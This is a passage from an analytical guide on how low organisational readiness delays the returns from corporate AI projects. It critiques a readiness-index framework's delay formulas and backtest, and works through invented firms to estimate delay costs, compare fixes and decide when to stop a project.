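| Bottleneck of 0.34 on the value | 4 | 9 | 17 | 29 | 33 | 34 |
| 1% monthly risk of stalling | 10 | 22 | 42 | 70 | 80 | 84 |

In month 18, the delay and the bottleneck both give 17%, but the firm with the delay eventually gets three times as much as the firm with the bottleneck. The 16% reduction in the stall row is an average across projects. Most projects deliver their full value and the rest deliver none, which matters to a firm that has only one project.

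### Why preparation takes longer at some firms

The formulas above take the delay as given. Economists usually explain it by modelling the cost of changing quickly. In an *adjustment-cost model*, a firm can reorganise faster if it pays more, and it chooses the speed with the lowest total cost.

A common assumption is that the monthly cost of change rises with the square of its speed, so doing the same reorganisation in half the time costs twice as much in total. Suppose a firm would spend $300,000 to reorganise in 12 months or $600,000 to do it in six, and forgoes $100,000 of gains each month until it finishes. Six months is the cheapest choice, at $1.2 million including the forgone gains. Twelve months and three months would each cost $1.5 million.

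If the gains were only $25,000 a month, the firm would do best to take 12 months. If the gains stayed at $100,000 but the reorganisation cost 2.25 times as much at any speed, the firm would take nine months instead of six, a delay factor of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the delay factor is the square root of the ratio of costs. A slow firm may therefore be making a sensible choice given its costs, and it would move faster on a more valuable project, which none of the five formulas allows for.

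Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, fitted a model of this kind to surveys of management at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. They treated good management as a stock that a firm builds by investing and that wears out over time. They estimated that this stock costs more to adjust than physical capital such as machinery, and wears out faster. A firm that prepares years before it buys a system may therefore have to repeat some of that preparation.

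Other economists attribute the delay to uncertainty. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that doesn't know how well AI will suit its organisation and can wait, run a pilot or deploy a system in modules. Models like this are more realistic than a delay factor, but they require estimates of costs and probabilities that few firms have.

### Barr's formula for the delay

Barr's AI Transformation Gap Index is the most detailed attempt to convert readiness scores into months of delay. Barr argues that low readiness should delay a project's value rather than reduce it, comparing an unready firm to an undertrained marathon runner who finishes late but still earns a full medal. Barr also objects that the value estimate already allows for how well a firm will carry out the project, so discounting it for low readiness counts the same risk twice.

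An earlier version of the framework delayed the software at unprepared firms but left every firm's midpoint at month 18. At some firms the money then arrived 17 months before the software. The current version calculates the midpoint from the two scores:

t50 = 18 / (change score^0.40 × data score^0.60)

Because the two exponents add up to 1, the bottom of the fraction is a kind of weighted average of the scores, and the delay factor is 1 divided by that average. A firm that scores 0.5 on both takes twice as long. Barr also flattens the curve by which the firm adopts AI:

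steepness = normal steepness × (0.55 + 0.45 × change score) × (0.50 + 0.50 × data score)

| | Change score | Data score | Delay factor | Midpoint (months) | Steepness, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 19.3 | 0.94 |
| Barr's example of an unready firm | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 26.9 | 0.71 |
| Zions | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 35.5 | 0.59 |

The steepness formula doesn't affect the money in Barr's worked example for Zions, because the value ramp keeps its normal steepness of 0.18. If that ramp were 41% flatter, like the adoption curve, the gain would take about 41 months to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 24.

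The marathon comparison is persuasive about firms that finish, but Barr acknowledges that unready firms are more likely to stall, and none of the formulas includes that risk. The objection to counting a risk twice is sound, but it applies to any adjustment, including a delay. Barr has no data on whether unready firms eventually reach the full gain.

### Where the exponents come from

The exponents, 0.40 for change capacity and 0.60 for data readiness, make data matter more. Barr attributes this to an empirical finding that data readiness limits the speed of adoption more, and cites two sources. The study by Bloom and colleagues covers management practices, not data. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) reviews the evidence on computers and business performance, and concludes that organisational investments have a large influence on the value of computers. If anything, that is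 a reason to give change capacity the larger exponent.

In Barr's own tests, too, leaving change capacity out of the model lowered the correlation with firms' later profit margins more than leaving out data readiness did (by 0.109 compared with 0.073). These results are hard to interpret, because the score that Barr compared with profit margins is a plain average of six other scores and includes neither change capacity nor data readiness.

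Evidence from AI adoption is only slightly more helpful. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examined which public companies adopted OpenAI's enterprise products. Doubling a company's accumulated spending per employee on sales and administration, a common stand-in for organisational capital, went with a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of adopting in a given year, compared with 0.6 points for doubling capitalised software. Neither link was statistically significant once the researchers left out technology companies and heavy spenders on research. The comparison also covers whether companies adopted, not how long they took, and software is a poor measure of data.

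*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found a connection between firms' earlier shift to remote work and their later adoption of generative AI, which it measured from job adverts. It recommends tracking a firm's earlier organisational investments when measuring its readiness. Neither study gives an exponent to use in a model.

The split between the exponents matters very little for a firm like Zions, whose scores are similar. Barr tested exponents for change capacity from 0.30 to 0.50, setting the data exponent so that the two sum to 1. Across that range, the midpoint for Zions moves only between 35 and 36 months.

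The sum of the exponents matters far more than the split, and Barr didn't justify it. Zions's midpoint would be month 25 if they added up to 0.5 and month 70 if they added up to 2. An error of 0.1 in the scores also matters more than the split. Raising both of Zions's scores by 0.1 gives a midpoint of about 30 months, and lowering both by 0.1 gives 44. Scores based on a public filing can easily be wrong by that much, especially as Barr scored Zions's data partly on what the bank had not disclosed.

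A modeller with records of past projects can estimate an exponent directly. In the invented comparison of insurers, Aldwick took 11 months to get a first gain from its claims system and Brenton took 17. Their change scores were 0.70 and 0.30. If their data was equally good and nothing else differed, the exponent for change capacity is:

ln(17/11) / ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.51

But Brenton's score could have been anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, which puts the exponent between 0.35 and 0.78. One pair of firms is not enough to estimate the exponent, and estimating both exponents would take dozens of projects with varied scores.

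### Scores on different scales

Barr gives inconsistent ranges for the scores. The text allows 0.50 to 1.00 for both, while the scoring table starts at 0.60 for change capacity and 0.55 for data. Barr lowered the minimum in the text because Zions's change score of 0.55 fell below the old one, but Zions's data score of 0.48 is still below the new minimum of 0.50.

The choice of scale changes the estimated delay. Aldwick's scores of 0.70 and 0.63 come from a scale that starts at 0, and putting them into the formula unconverted gives a midpoint of about 27 months. If Barr's scale really starts at 0.50, the same firm's scores should be 0.85 and about 0.82, which give a midpoint of about 22 months. A modeller should check how an assessor defined the lowest score before putting that assessor's scores into someone else's formula.

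The framework also has several versions, which give different midpoints for Zions. The formula above gives 35.5 months, and the accompanying spreadsheet adds three months. Barr's simulation code uses a later starting point for firms that already use more AI, which moves the midpoint to month 67, beyond the five years that Barr assumes an investor holds a company.

### How the haircut comes back

Barr argues against a haircut for readiness, but the framework still multiplies the final value by a score for the risks from vendor dependence, fast competitors and regulation. For Zions this score is 0.71, a haircut of 29%. This haircut is defensible because these risks are separate from change capacity and data readiness and could permanently reduce what the firm earns.

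However, the instructions are inconsistent on this point. One version of the final formula labels the multiplier on the value at sale as the score for change capacity and data. Barr's questionnaire also has users calculate the multiplier from those two scores and the timing from the other three risks, which is the reverse of the main text. Anyone following the questionnaire for Zions would take 49% off the value for low readiness, the kind of discount Barr rejects.

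The framework's bottleneck formula is another haircut. Barr divides a firm's potential gain into seven parts, such as labour productivity and working capital, and multiplies each part by a bottleneck score. For labour productivity at Zions, the three inputs are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.42, and the formula gives 0.38. That is close to their ordinary average of 0.39, so the 62% cut comes from all three inputs being low rather than from a single bottleneck.

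### Counting weak data twice

Three of the seven parts include a score for data infrastructure among their bottleneck inputs. Zions scores 4.5 out of 10 on it, mainly because its separate brands run on old systems. Barr gives Zions 0.48 for data readiness for much the same reason. The same weakness therefore lowers the gain from those three parts and delays the whole gain.

That could be right if poor data both slowed the project and limited the result, but the two effects are hard to combine. If the delay is the time it takes to repair the data, the bottleneck should have eased by the end of it. The framework keeps both scores fixed, so Zions in effect spends an extra 17 months on the problem without easing the bottleneck. The same objection applies to the organisation, because a score for AI leadership and governance enters four of the seven parts. A modeller who wants both effects should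 let the bottleneck score rise as the firm finishes its preparation.

There is also a more serious problem. Barr values only the gains a firm has yet to receive, so the framework has to estimate how much the firm has already received. It places the firm on a standard timeline based on its current AI scores, which puts Zions at 23.8 months. With a midpoint of 35.5 months, the framework estimates that Zions already has 11% of its full gain and will get the other 89% over the next five years.

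If Zions's data score were 0.90 instead of 0.48, the midpoint would fall to about 24 months. The formula would then count 48% of the gain as already achieved and 52% as still to come, so better data would reduce the projected future gain by about two-fifths. Barr's notes to the example make the same comparison with slightly different figures, 68% still to come for a bank with good data and 89% for Zions, and describe the 68% as an advantage.

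The error arises because a new readiness score changes the modelled gains for past months as well as future ones. If Zions cleans up its data next year, that can't raise its gains from last year. A modeller can avoid this by starting from the firm's current gain and applying the delay only to future months.

### What the backtest covers

Barr tested the framework on past data, scoring ten companies outside finance from what they had disclosed by the end of 2021. Barr then compared the scores with the change in each company's profit margin (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) over the next two years. The rank correlation was 0.818, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the companies in the same order.

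The test doesn't involve the delay formula. It includes no readiness scores and no dates when a project began or produced value, so every midpoint in the framework could be wrong without changing the result. It also doesn't support the bottleneck, since Barr got the same correlation from an ordinary average.

The result is fragile even as a test of the AI scores. The three companies with the highest scores, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce and ServiceNow, all sell software, and their margins rose the most. Among the other seven, the correlation calculated from Barr's published figures is only about 0.33. Within each of two pairs of companies, the change in margin is also the same, and giving tied companies equal ranks, the usual method, lowers the overall correlation to 0.77. Barr presents the result as consistent with the framework but not as proof of cause, and lists several weaknesses, including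 the small sample and the same team choosing both the parameters and the scores.

Testing the delay would require scoring firms' readiness before their projects start, recording when each gain begins and when it reaches half of its final level, and keeping stalled projects in the results. If firms with a predicted delay factor of 1.5 took about 1.5 times as long as ready firms and then caught up, the evidence would support Barr's approach. If they levelled off at a lower gain, a haircut would fit better.

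### Choosing for one project

Until somebody runs such a test, the modeller has to choose according to the obstacle behind each low score. The modeller should move the midpoint if the firm can fix the problem, and reduce the run-rate value if it cannot.

The firm, as well as the modeller, can choose between a haircut and a delay, as Aldwick can with its claims files. If Aldwick launches the system only for the 70% of claims with usable files, it takes a 30% haircut with little delay. If it corrects the files first, it takes a delay with no haircut. A forecast that includes both the 30% loss and the months of correction assumes that Aldwick gains nothing from correcting the files.

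When the assessor has a dated plan, adding the extra months from that plan is better than using a readiness score. Aldwick's data work would take 35 weeks. If a well-prepared insurer would need 15, the extra 20 weeks add about 4.6 months and move the midpoint from 18 to 22.6 months. Barr's formula, using only the data score of 0.63, adds 5.7 months. The estimates are close here, but only the first is based on tasks that somebody can check. Adding months also works better for delays that don't depend on project length. A legal review that runs two months over delays a six-month project and an 18-month project by the same two months, but a delay factor would add three times as much to the longer one.

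The risk of stalling should remain separate from the other adjustments, because it calls for different evidence and a different response. The full calculation is then:

expected gain in month t = V × h × R(t) × S(t), with t50 = 18 + extra months

Each term needs its own justification. If the firm has a record of finishing what it starts, r can be close to zero, and if every obstacle is temporary, h is 1.

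Finally, the modeller should calculate the result with at least one alternative, such as a 30% haircut in place of the delay. If the project is worth doing either way, the choice of formula doesn't matter. If the answer changes, the modeller should tell the decision-maker that it depends on whether the firm is assumed to catch up eventually, and look for earlier projects at the firm that started late. The gains from those projects a few years on are the best available evidence of whether the firm catches up.

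## Calculate what the delay costs and which fix is worth most

Once the modeller has chosen a formula, they can calculate what the delay costs. Denholm, an invented distributor, wants an AI system to process its customers' orders. Once it is fully in use, the system will bring in $1 million a month. Licences, computing and support will cost $0.4 million a month from the first day. Denholm's managers look five years ahead.

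If nothing holds the firm back, the ramp reaches its midpoint in month 18. Its steepness is 0.38, the figure Barr uses for a firm's first wave of AI, so the gain takes about 12 months to rise from 10% to 90% of its full value. In Barr's formulas, low readiness delays the midpoint and flattens the ramp.

The table compares three versions of Denholm. One is fully ready, one has Barr's scores for an unready firm (0.70 for change capacity and 0.65 for data), and one has the scores Barr gave Zions (0.55 and 0.48). Amounts are in millions of dollars over five years. The table leaves out project work and lost output, and including them would lower every net figure.

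| | Fully ready | 0.70 and 0.65 | 0.55 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (month) | 18.0 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| Gross value | 42.0 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Running costs | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| **Net value** | **18.0** | **9.1** | **0.5** |
| Net value, discounted at 10% a year | 11.7 | 4.4 | −2.2 |
| Deepest point of the running total | −5.4 | −8.3 | −11.2 |
| Payback (month) | 30 | 45 | 59 |

Gross value is the sum of the 60 monthly gains, each read off the ramp at the middle of the month. Because the S-curve is symmetrical, the gains before its midpoint at month 18 make up for the shortfall after it, so the total is the same as if the full $1 million a month had begun at the midpoint. That gives 60 − 18 = 42 months of full gain. The discounted row applies the 10% annual rate as 0.83% a month.

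### What the delay costs Denholm

If the ramp finishes well before the horizon ends, the loss is roughly the months of delay multiplied by the monthly run-rate value. With scores of 0.70 and 0.65, Denholm reaches its midpoint 8.9 months late and loses $8.9 million.

That is 21% of the gross value but 49% of the net value, because Denholm pays the same running costs whether or not the gain arrives. Each month of delay moves payback back by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 months, since Denholm also has to recover the extra running costs. If the supplier let Denholm start paying 8.9 months later, the firm would save $3.6 million, two-fifths of the loss. Negotiating a contract's start date can therefore be worth as much as a lot of data cleaning.

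The project breaks even over five years if the midpoint falls in month 36. With discounting, the break-even month is about 32. The version of Denholm with Zions's scores reaches its midpoint in month 35.5, so it makes a small profit before discounting but a loss in present value.

The steepness of the ramp has little effect on the cost of delay. Flattening it to 71% of its normal steepness, with the midpoint still in month 18, costs Denholm about $25,000 out of $42 million. Using a steepness of 0.18, which Barr applies to financial gains, instead of 0.38 leaves the percentage loss at 21%. An estimator with limited time should spend it on estimating the midpoint.

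Over ten years the fully ready firm earns $102.0 million gross and the delayed one $93.1 million. The loss is still $8.9 million, but that is now only about 9% of what the fully ready firm earns. A 21% haircut would remove 21% over any period. Treating the loss as a haircut instead of a delay therefore gives the same five-year total here, but a ten-year total that is $12.6 million lower.

The gap is even wider for an owner who plans to sell the company. In month 60, the delayed Denholm and the ready one both earn the full $1 million a month. That is $7.2 million a year after running costs, and a buyer paying ten times yearly profit would add $72 million to the price of either. With the haircut, the system would earn $0.79 million a month and add about $47 million.

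### When a delay compounds

A delay compounds when it costs more than its length multiplied by the run-rate value. Barr claims that a firm with scores of 0.70 and 0.65 loses 38% to 52% of its five-year value, "depending on the wave mix", but doesn't show the calculation. The single ramp in the example gives a loss of 21%.

Most of the difference arises because Barr treats AI as three successive waves. The first is machine learning and basic automation, the second is generative AI and agents, and the third is largely autonomous systems. Their midpoints for a ready firm are months 18, 36 and 60. The table divides Denholm's $1 million a month among the waves in proportion to the ceiling Barr gives each one. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

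| Wave | Run-rate value a month | Midpoint, ready and delayed | Five-year value, ready | Five-year value, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 18 and 26.9 | 16.80 | 13.25 |
| Second | 0.35 | 36 and 53.8 | 8.40 | 2.35 |
| Third | 0.25 | 60 and 89.6 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **25.74** | **15.60** |

The loss is now 39%, near the bottom of Barr's range. For the loss to reach 52% with the first two waves alone, the second would have to provide almost three-quarters of the run-rate value.

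The delay factor multiplies every midpoint, so the second wave arrives 17.8 months late and the third 29.6 months late. That assumes Denholm is as unready for the second wave as it was for the first, even though it will have worked with AI for years by then. If the firm fixes its data and management once, and each wave is 8.9 months late, the loss is 27%. Barr's larger figure is right only for a firm whose readiness never improves.

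Real delays can compound in four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Projects that depend on earlier ones.** If Denholm can't start forecasting its stock until the order system has produced clean records, a late order system delays both projects. With forecasting worth $0.3 million a month, each month of delay costs $1.3 million instead of $1 million. Of the four, this one has the most direct evidence. The technology company that Pereira and colleagues studied, for example, built its sales assistant on its customer support platform. McElheran and colleagues also report that factories using AI had usually invested heavily in digital records and cloud computing beforehand. But rich, well-run firms buy all of these things, so the pattern may partly reflect who can afford them. Estimates should count only the later projects that can't start without the earlier one.

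**Learning from use.** Staff improve with practice, and a working system generates data that can improve it further. According to MIT Sloan, the US manufacturers that adopted AI early and survived grew faster than others after they adjusted their processes and used the data from their AI systems. The ramp already includes some learning, which is one reason the gain rises. Extra learning belongs in the calculation only if it raises the run-rate value or shortens the next project.

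There is also evidence against adopting AI early. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) tests whether firms with AI skills gain more when AI is better developed for their field. The estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant among firms that hired AI specialists in 2016 or 2017, but about eight times as large and significant among the rest. The study concludes that firms that adopted too early missed the benefit. However, its "late" group is every firm that hired no AI specialists in those two years, so the two groups may differ in much more than timing.

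A competitor that cuts its costs first can cut its prices and take customers who may not return. The best data on this are about robot adoption. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. The 598 that bought robots employed a fifth of the sector's workers. Their value added grew by about 20% more than that of similar firms, and the exporters among them lowered their prices.

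Part of this growth came from other firms' losses. Where competitors' robot adoption was 10 percentage points higher, a firm's employment fell by 2.5% and its value added by 2.1%. For value added, the data are compatible with anything from a 5% fall to a 1% rise. The study doesn't show whether a firm that adopts nine months after its rivals loses as much as one that never adopts, or whether it wins the business back.

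A firm that delays may lose market share even while its prices rise and its workload holds steady. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models an expensive law firm and a cheaper challenger whose service improves. The expensive firm loses work and raises its prices, since its remaining clients are less inclined to switch. If the whole market is growing, its hours can hold steady while its share falls.

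Barr estimates this danger as the yearly chance that a firm loses at least one point of market share or 1.5 points of profit margin. For Zions the estimate is 2.6% a year, so the bank's 17.5 months of delay would add a chance of just under 4%. That is smaller than Barr's warnings of a "compounding competitive disadvantage" suggest, and it relies on an assumed scale that Barr has not yet tested.

If lost customers do stay away, the delay also permanently reduces Denholm's run-rate value. If each month of delay removes 1% of that value, the five-year loss rises from 21% to 28%, and the ten-year loss from 9% to 17%.

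A project that takes longer has more time to lose its sponsor or its budget. If the risk of abandonment is 1% a month up to the midpoint, the delay costs 28% of gross value on average, instead of 21%.

An estimator should start with the simple loss of $8.9 million and add to it only where someone can name the dependent project, rival or past stalls that justify the increase. Multiplying the loss by a general allowance for compounding would hide the most important assumption.

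### When a late start gains from better technology

A late starter may get a better system. For Denholm to be no worse off over five years, the newer technology would have to raise the run-rate value by 27% (42.0 ÷ 33.1 = 1.27). Even then, the late starter would match an early starter only if the early starter couldn't upgrade.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* bases its model on that condition. A firm can install a full system now, run a pilot, or wait until the next period to see how good the technology has become. A system installed now captures only part of the later improvement, and the paper calls that part the system's modularity. Modularity is high when the firm can replace one AI model with another without rebuilding everything around it.

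In this invented case, a full system costs $12 million to install and earns $10 million in the first period. By the second period, a full system built on the newest models would earn $30 million, and money received then counts at 90% of its face value. Running a full system makes the firm 20% better at using AI. A pilot costs $1 million and makes it 10% better.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
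| Install now, capture 20% of the improvement | 10 − 12 + 0.9 × 1.2 × 14 | 13.1 |
| Install now, capture 80% | 10 − 12 + 0.9 × 1.2 × 26 | 26.1 |
| Wait | 0.9 × (30 − 12) | 16.2 |
| Pilot, and the lessons carry over | −1 + 0.9 × (33 − 12) | 17.9 |
| Pilot, and they don't | −1 + 0.9 × (30 − 12) | 15.2 |

In the model, installing now is the best choice if the system can capture more than about 42% of the improvement. Below that, the pilot is better, but only because the firm learns something it can use later. A pilot on specially prepared data, run by a team that then disbands, is worse than doing nothing. The model describes no real firms and leaves out competitors, and its author works for a venture capital firm.

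An unready firm's delay is usually not this kind of waiting. Denholm, for example, has already signed its contract and is paying $0.4 million a month while its gains are delayed. An unready firm can benefit from better models only if its system can switch to them, or if it holds off signing while it prepares.

### Which fix saves more months

Denholm has scores of 0.70 and 0.65 and could raise either score by 0.20. The table shows how many months earlier the midpoint would arrive in each case, under Barr's exponents and two alternatives.

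| | Barr's exponents (change 0.40, data 0.60) | Equal exponents | Exponents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise data readiness to 0.85 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Raise change capacity to 0.90 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Barr's formula ranks the data fix first, but swapping the exponents reverses the order. Barr's evidence for giving data the larger exponent is weak, so the formula isn't a reliable way to choose between the fixes. It is more useful for estimating how much time they save, because either fix alone saves roughly three or four months under all three assumptions. Making both saves 6.2 months with Barr's exponents, slightly less than the sum of their separate savings.

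Each month saved is worth about $0.8 million in present value, so Denholm should pay at most $3.2 million for the data fix and $2.1 million for the change fix. If repairing the data costs $2.5 million and reorganising the approval process costs $0.8 million, the data fix leaves a gain of $0.7 million and the change fix leaves $1.3 million. The change fix would then be worth more, even though it saves fewer months.

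The formula also leaves out the time it takes to raise a score. If Denholm spends six months repairing its data before starting the project, the midpoint comes 22.9 months after the project starts, in month 28.9. That is two months later than if it had repaired nothing. Denholm would still be $0.4 million better off before paying for the repair, because it saves six months of running costs. A repair that takes longer than about 6.7 months costs more than it saves, even if the work is free. Repairs that run alongside the project avoid this problem.

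### Repair the data first, or start with one use

Some firms repair their data across the whole company before they start using AI. This makes sense when several planned uses need the same records, because the firm can correct a shared customer list once, while separate teams may each correct their own copy. Pereira and colleagues quote an Accenture finding that 61% of companies that had expanded their use of AI had a large, accurate set of data, compared with 38% of those stuck in trials. Better data may not have caused the expansion, since companies good at managing data are probably also good at expanding AI. Accenture also has an interest in the finding because it sells help with both.

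The alternative is to pick one use and repair only what it needs. In the Stanford study, 73% of the successful projects deliberately started small, and every project whose method the researchers could identify had developed in repeated short steps. Starting small also reveals which faults matter. The logistics company that automated its invoices stopped at 85% accuracy, because its president preferred clearing the backlog at once to waiting for 95%. A firm that had set out to perfect its records would have been paying for accuracy it didn't need. One executive in the study reported that partners who had expected to spend two months cleaning a set of data saw AI flag all its problems within a day. (Finding faults is quicker than fixing them, so the two months didn't all disappear.)

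None of this proves that starting small works better, since the study has no failed projects to compare.

Denholm can use its own figures to decide whether to start with the orders that customers already send in a standard form. Suppose these orders bring in $0.3 million of its $1 million a month, running costs divide in the same proportion, and the records need one month of repair instead of six. Starting with them brings their gain forward by five months, and at $0.18 million a month after running costs, that is worth $0.9 million. If the early start distracts the team and the remaining orders slip by two months, Denholm loses $0.84 million, which is nearly all of that gain. The decision therefore depends on whether the same few people have to do both jobs.

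For most firms, starting with one use is the better default. It delivers a gain sooner, and it replaces guesses about readiness with dates. But three kinds of preparation shouldn't wait for it:

- **Somebody to decide.** Naming one person who can settle questions every week costs almost nothing, and without it every later fix takes longer.
- **Records that don't exist yet.** Pereira and colleagues advise firms to save everything, since storage costs very little. Privacy law limits this, so customers' details need a legal reason and a deletion date.
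- **Permissions that every use needs.** The retail bank's method of hiding customers' names from outside models, for example, can serve every later project.

Large shared repairs come after the first use, when the firm knows which records the second and third will need.

### Put a range on every input

The $9.1 million figure is less certain than it looks. The table shows the results, in millions of dollars, of changing one input at a time for the version of Denholm with scores of 0.70 and 0.65.

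| Input | Range | Five-year net value |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint for a ready firm | 24 months to 12 | 0.2 to 18.0 |
| Sum of the two exponents | 2 to 0.5 | −4.1 to 14.0 |
| Run-rate value a month | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 15.7 |
| Running cost a month | 0.5 to 0.3 | 3.1 to 15.1 |
| Both readiness scores | 0.1 lower to 0.1 higher | 4.4 to 12.6 |
| Split between the exponents | 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.50 and 0.50 | 8.9 to 9.3 |
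| Steepness for a ready firm | 0.18 to 0.38 | 9.0 to 9.1 |

The usual lag for similar firms and the size of the eventual gain both matter more than Denholm's own scores. A month spent refining the readiness questionnaire would be better spent finding out how long the lag was at three comparable distributors. Similarly, in Barr's simulations, the price a buyer pays for each dollar of profit and the share of the potential gain that a firm captures account for 94% of the variation in return per dollar spent, while the feasibility scores account for 5%.

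The sum of the exponents in the delay formula has the widest range. Studying Denholm more closely can't narrow that range, so the estimator should also work out the delay from a dated plan and report both results.

Because several inputs can be wrong at once, an estimator can draw each one at random from its range several thousand times and report the share of results below zero. Inputs that tend to go wrong together have to move together in the draws, or the estimate will understate the risk. For example, a firm where few staff use the system may have both a low gain and a late midpoint.

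### Signs that come before the money

The money comes too late to warn anyone. The table shows Denholm's monthly gain in each of its three states.

| Month | Fully ready | 0.70 and 0.65 | 0.55 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $93,000 | $17,000 | $5,000 |
| 18 | $500,000 | $82,000 | $19,000 |
| 24 | $907,000 | $314,000 | $70,000 |

In month 12 even the ready firm earns less than a quarter of its running costs. By month 18, when the difference is obvious, Denholm has already spent $7.2 million. Company-wide profit margins don't help either, because *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that early-stage adopters had lower margins than non-adopters in one comparison and higher margins in another.

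Dated milestones give an earlier warning. Denholm's plan might have the system reading live orders by month 4, the first branch using it every week by month 9 and half the branches by month 15. If live access arrives in month 6 because one supplier was slow, the estimator adds two months to the midpoint and about $2 million to the cost. If it arrives late because every decision takes 50% longer than planned, the later steps will probably slip too, so the estimator multiplies the remaining time by 1.5. People report delays more honestly when doing so doesn't endanger their jobs. No firm in the cases Pereira and colleagues examined had punished anyone for a failed AI project.

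Once there are two reliable readings of the gain, the estimator can calculate the midpoint from them. Let s be the monthly gain as a share of the run-rate value, and x = ln(s / (1 − s)). On an S-shaped ramp, x rises in a straight line, so:

steepness = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

midpoint = t₂ − x₂ / steepness

If Denholm gains $50,000 in month 15 and $120,000 in month 18, x rises from −2.94 to −1.99. The curve then has a steepness of 0.32 and a midpoint at month 24.3, and the five-year net value is about $11.7 million.

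This assumes that the run-rate value is $1 million. If it is only $0.5 million, the same two readings give a midpoint of month 21.3 and a net loss of $4.7 million. By month 24 the monthly gain would be about $478,000 if the run-rate value is $1 million and $359,000 if it is $0.5 million. Denholm can find out sooner which value is right by counting the orders the system could handle but doesn't yet. If few are left, the gain is close to its maximum.

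### When to revise and when to stop

Denholm should recalculate whenever a milestone slips by more than a month, the sponsor leaves, the supplier changes its price, or a new model changes what the system can do. Otherwise a quarterly review is enough. Each revision should keep the old estimate beside the new one, to show whether the midpoint is moving back by three months every quarter, which would make it useless as a forecast.

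The decision to stop depends only on future costs and gains. By month 24, Denholm has spent $9.6 million that it can't recover, and the remaining 36 months will cost $14.4 million. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the midpoint comes before about month 45. If the midpoint falls between month 36 and about month 45, the project as a whole loses money, but finishing it loses less than stopping at month 24.

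The same arithmetic can keep a hopeless project alive, because at every review a little more of the cost lies in the past, so the calculation has to include the chance of success. If Denholm expects a midpoint in month 36, the remaining gain is $24 million, and committing to the full $14.4 million makes sense only if the chance of getting there is above 60%. Six more months would cost $2.4 million. If those months will show whether the system works, and success would then leave $12 million after the remaining costs, the extension is worthwhile at any chance above 20%. It is worth nothing if the review in month 30 will have no better evidence than the one in month 24, so managers should specify what new evidence they expect before they agree to the extension.

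Organisations sometimes continue AI projects that the people building them would stop. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) surveyed practitioners about AI systems their organisations had abandoned, and about systems that went ahead when the practitioners thought they should have been dropped. It asked who took part in each decision, at what stage, and what might lead the organisation to reconsider. Denholm can answer these questions in advance by naming who may stop the project, asking the people who build and use the system for their views before the sponsor speaks, and writing down what would justify trying again, such as a cheaper model or complete records.

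When the system reaches its midpoint, or when managers stop it, Denholm should record the actual date beside the first forecast. If the forecast was month 27 and the midpoint came in month 33, the project took 1.2 times as long as expected. One ratio means little, but after five or six projects, including any that stalled, the firm will have its own measure of how late its AI projects run, which it can use instead of exponents estimated by others.
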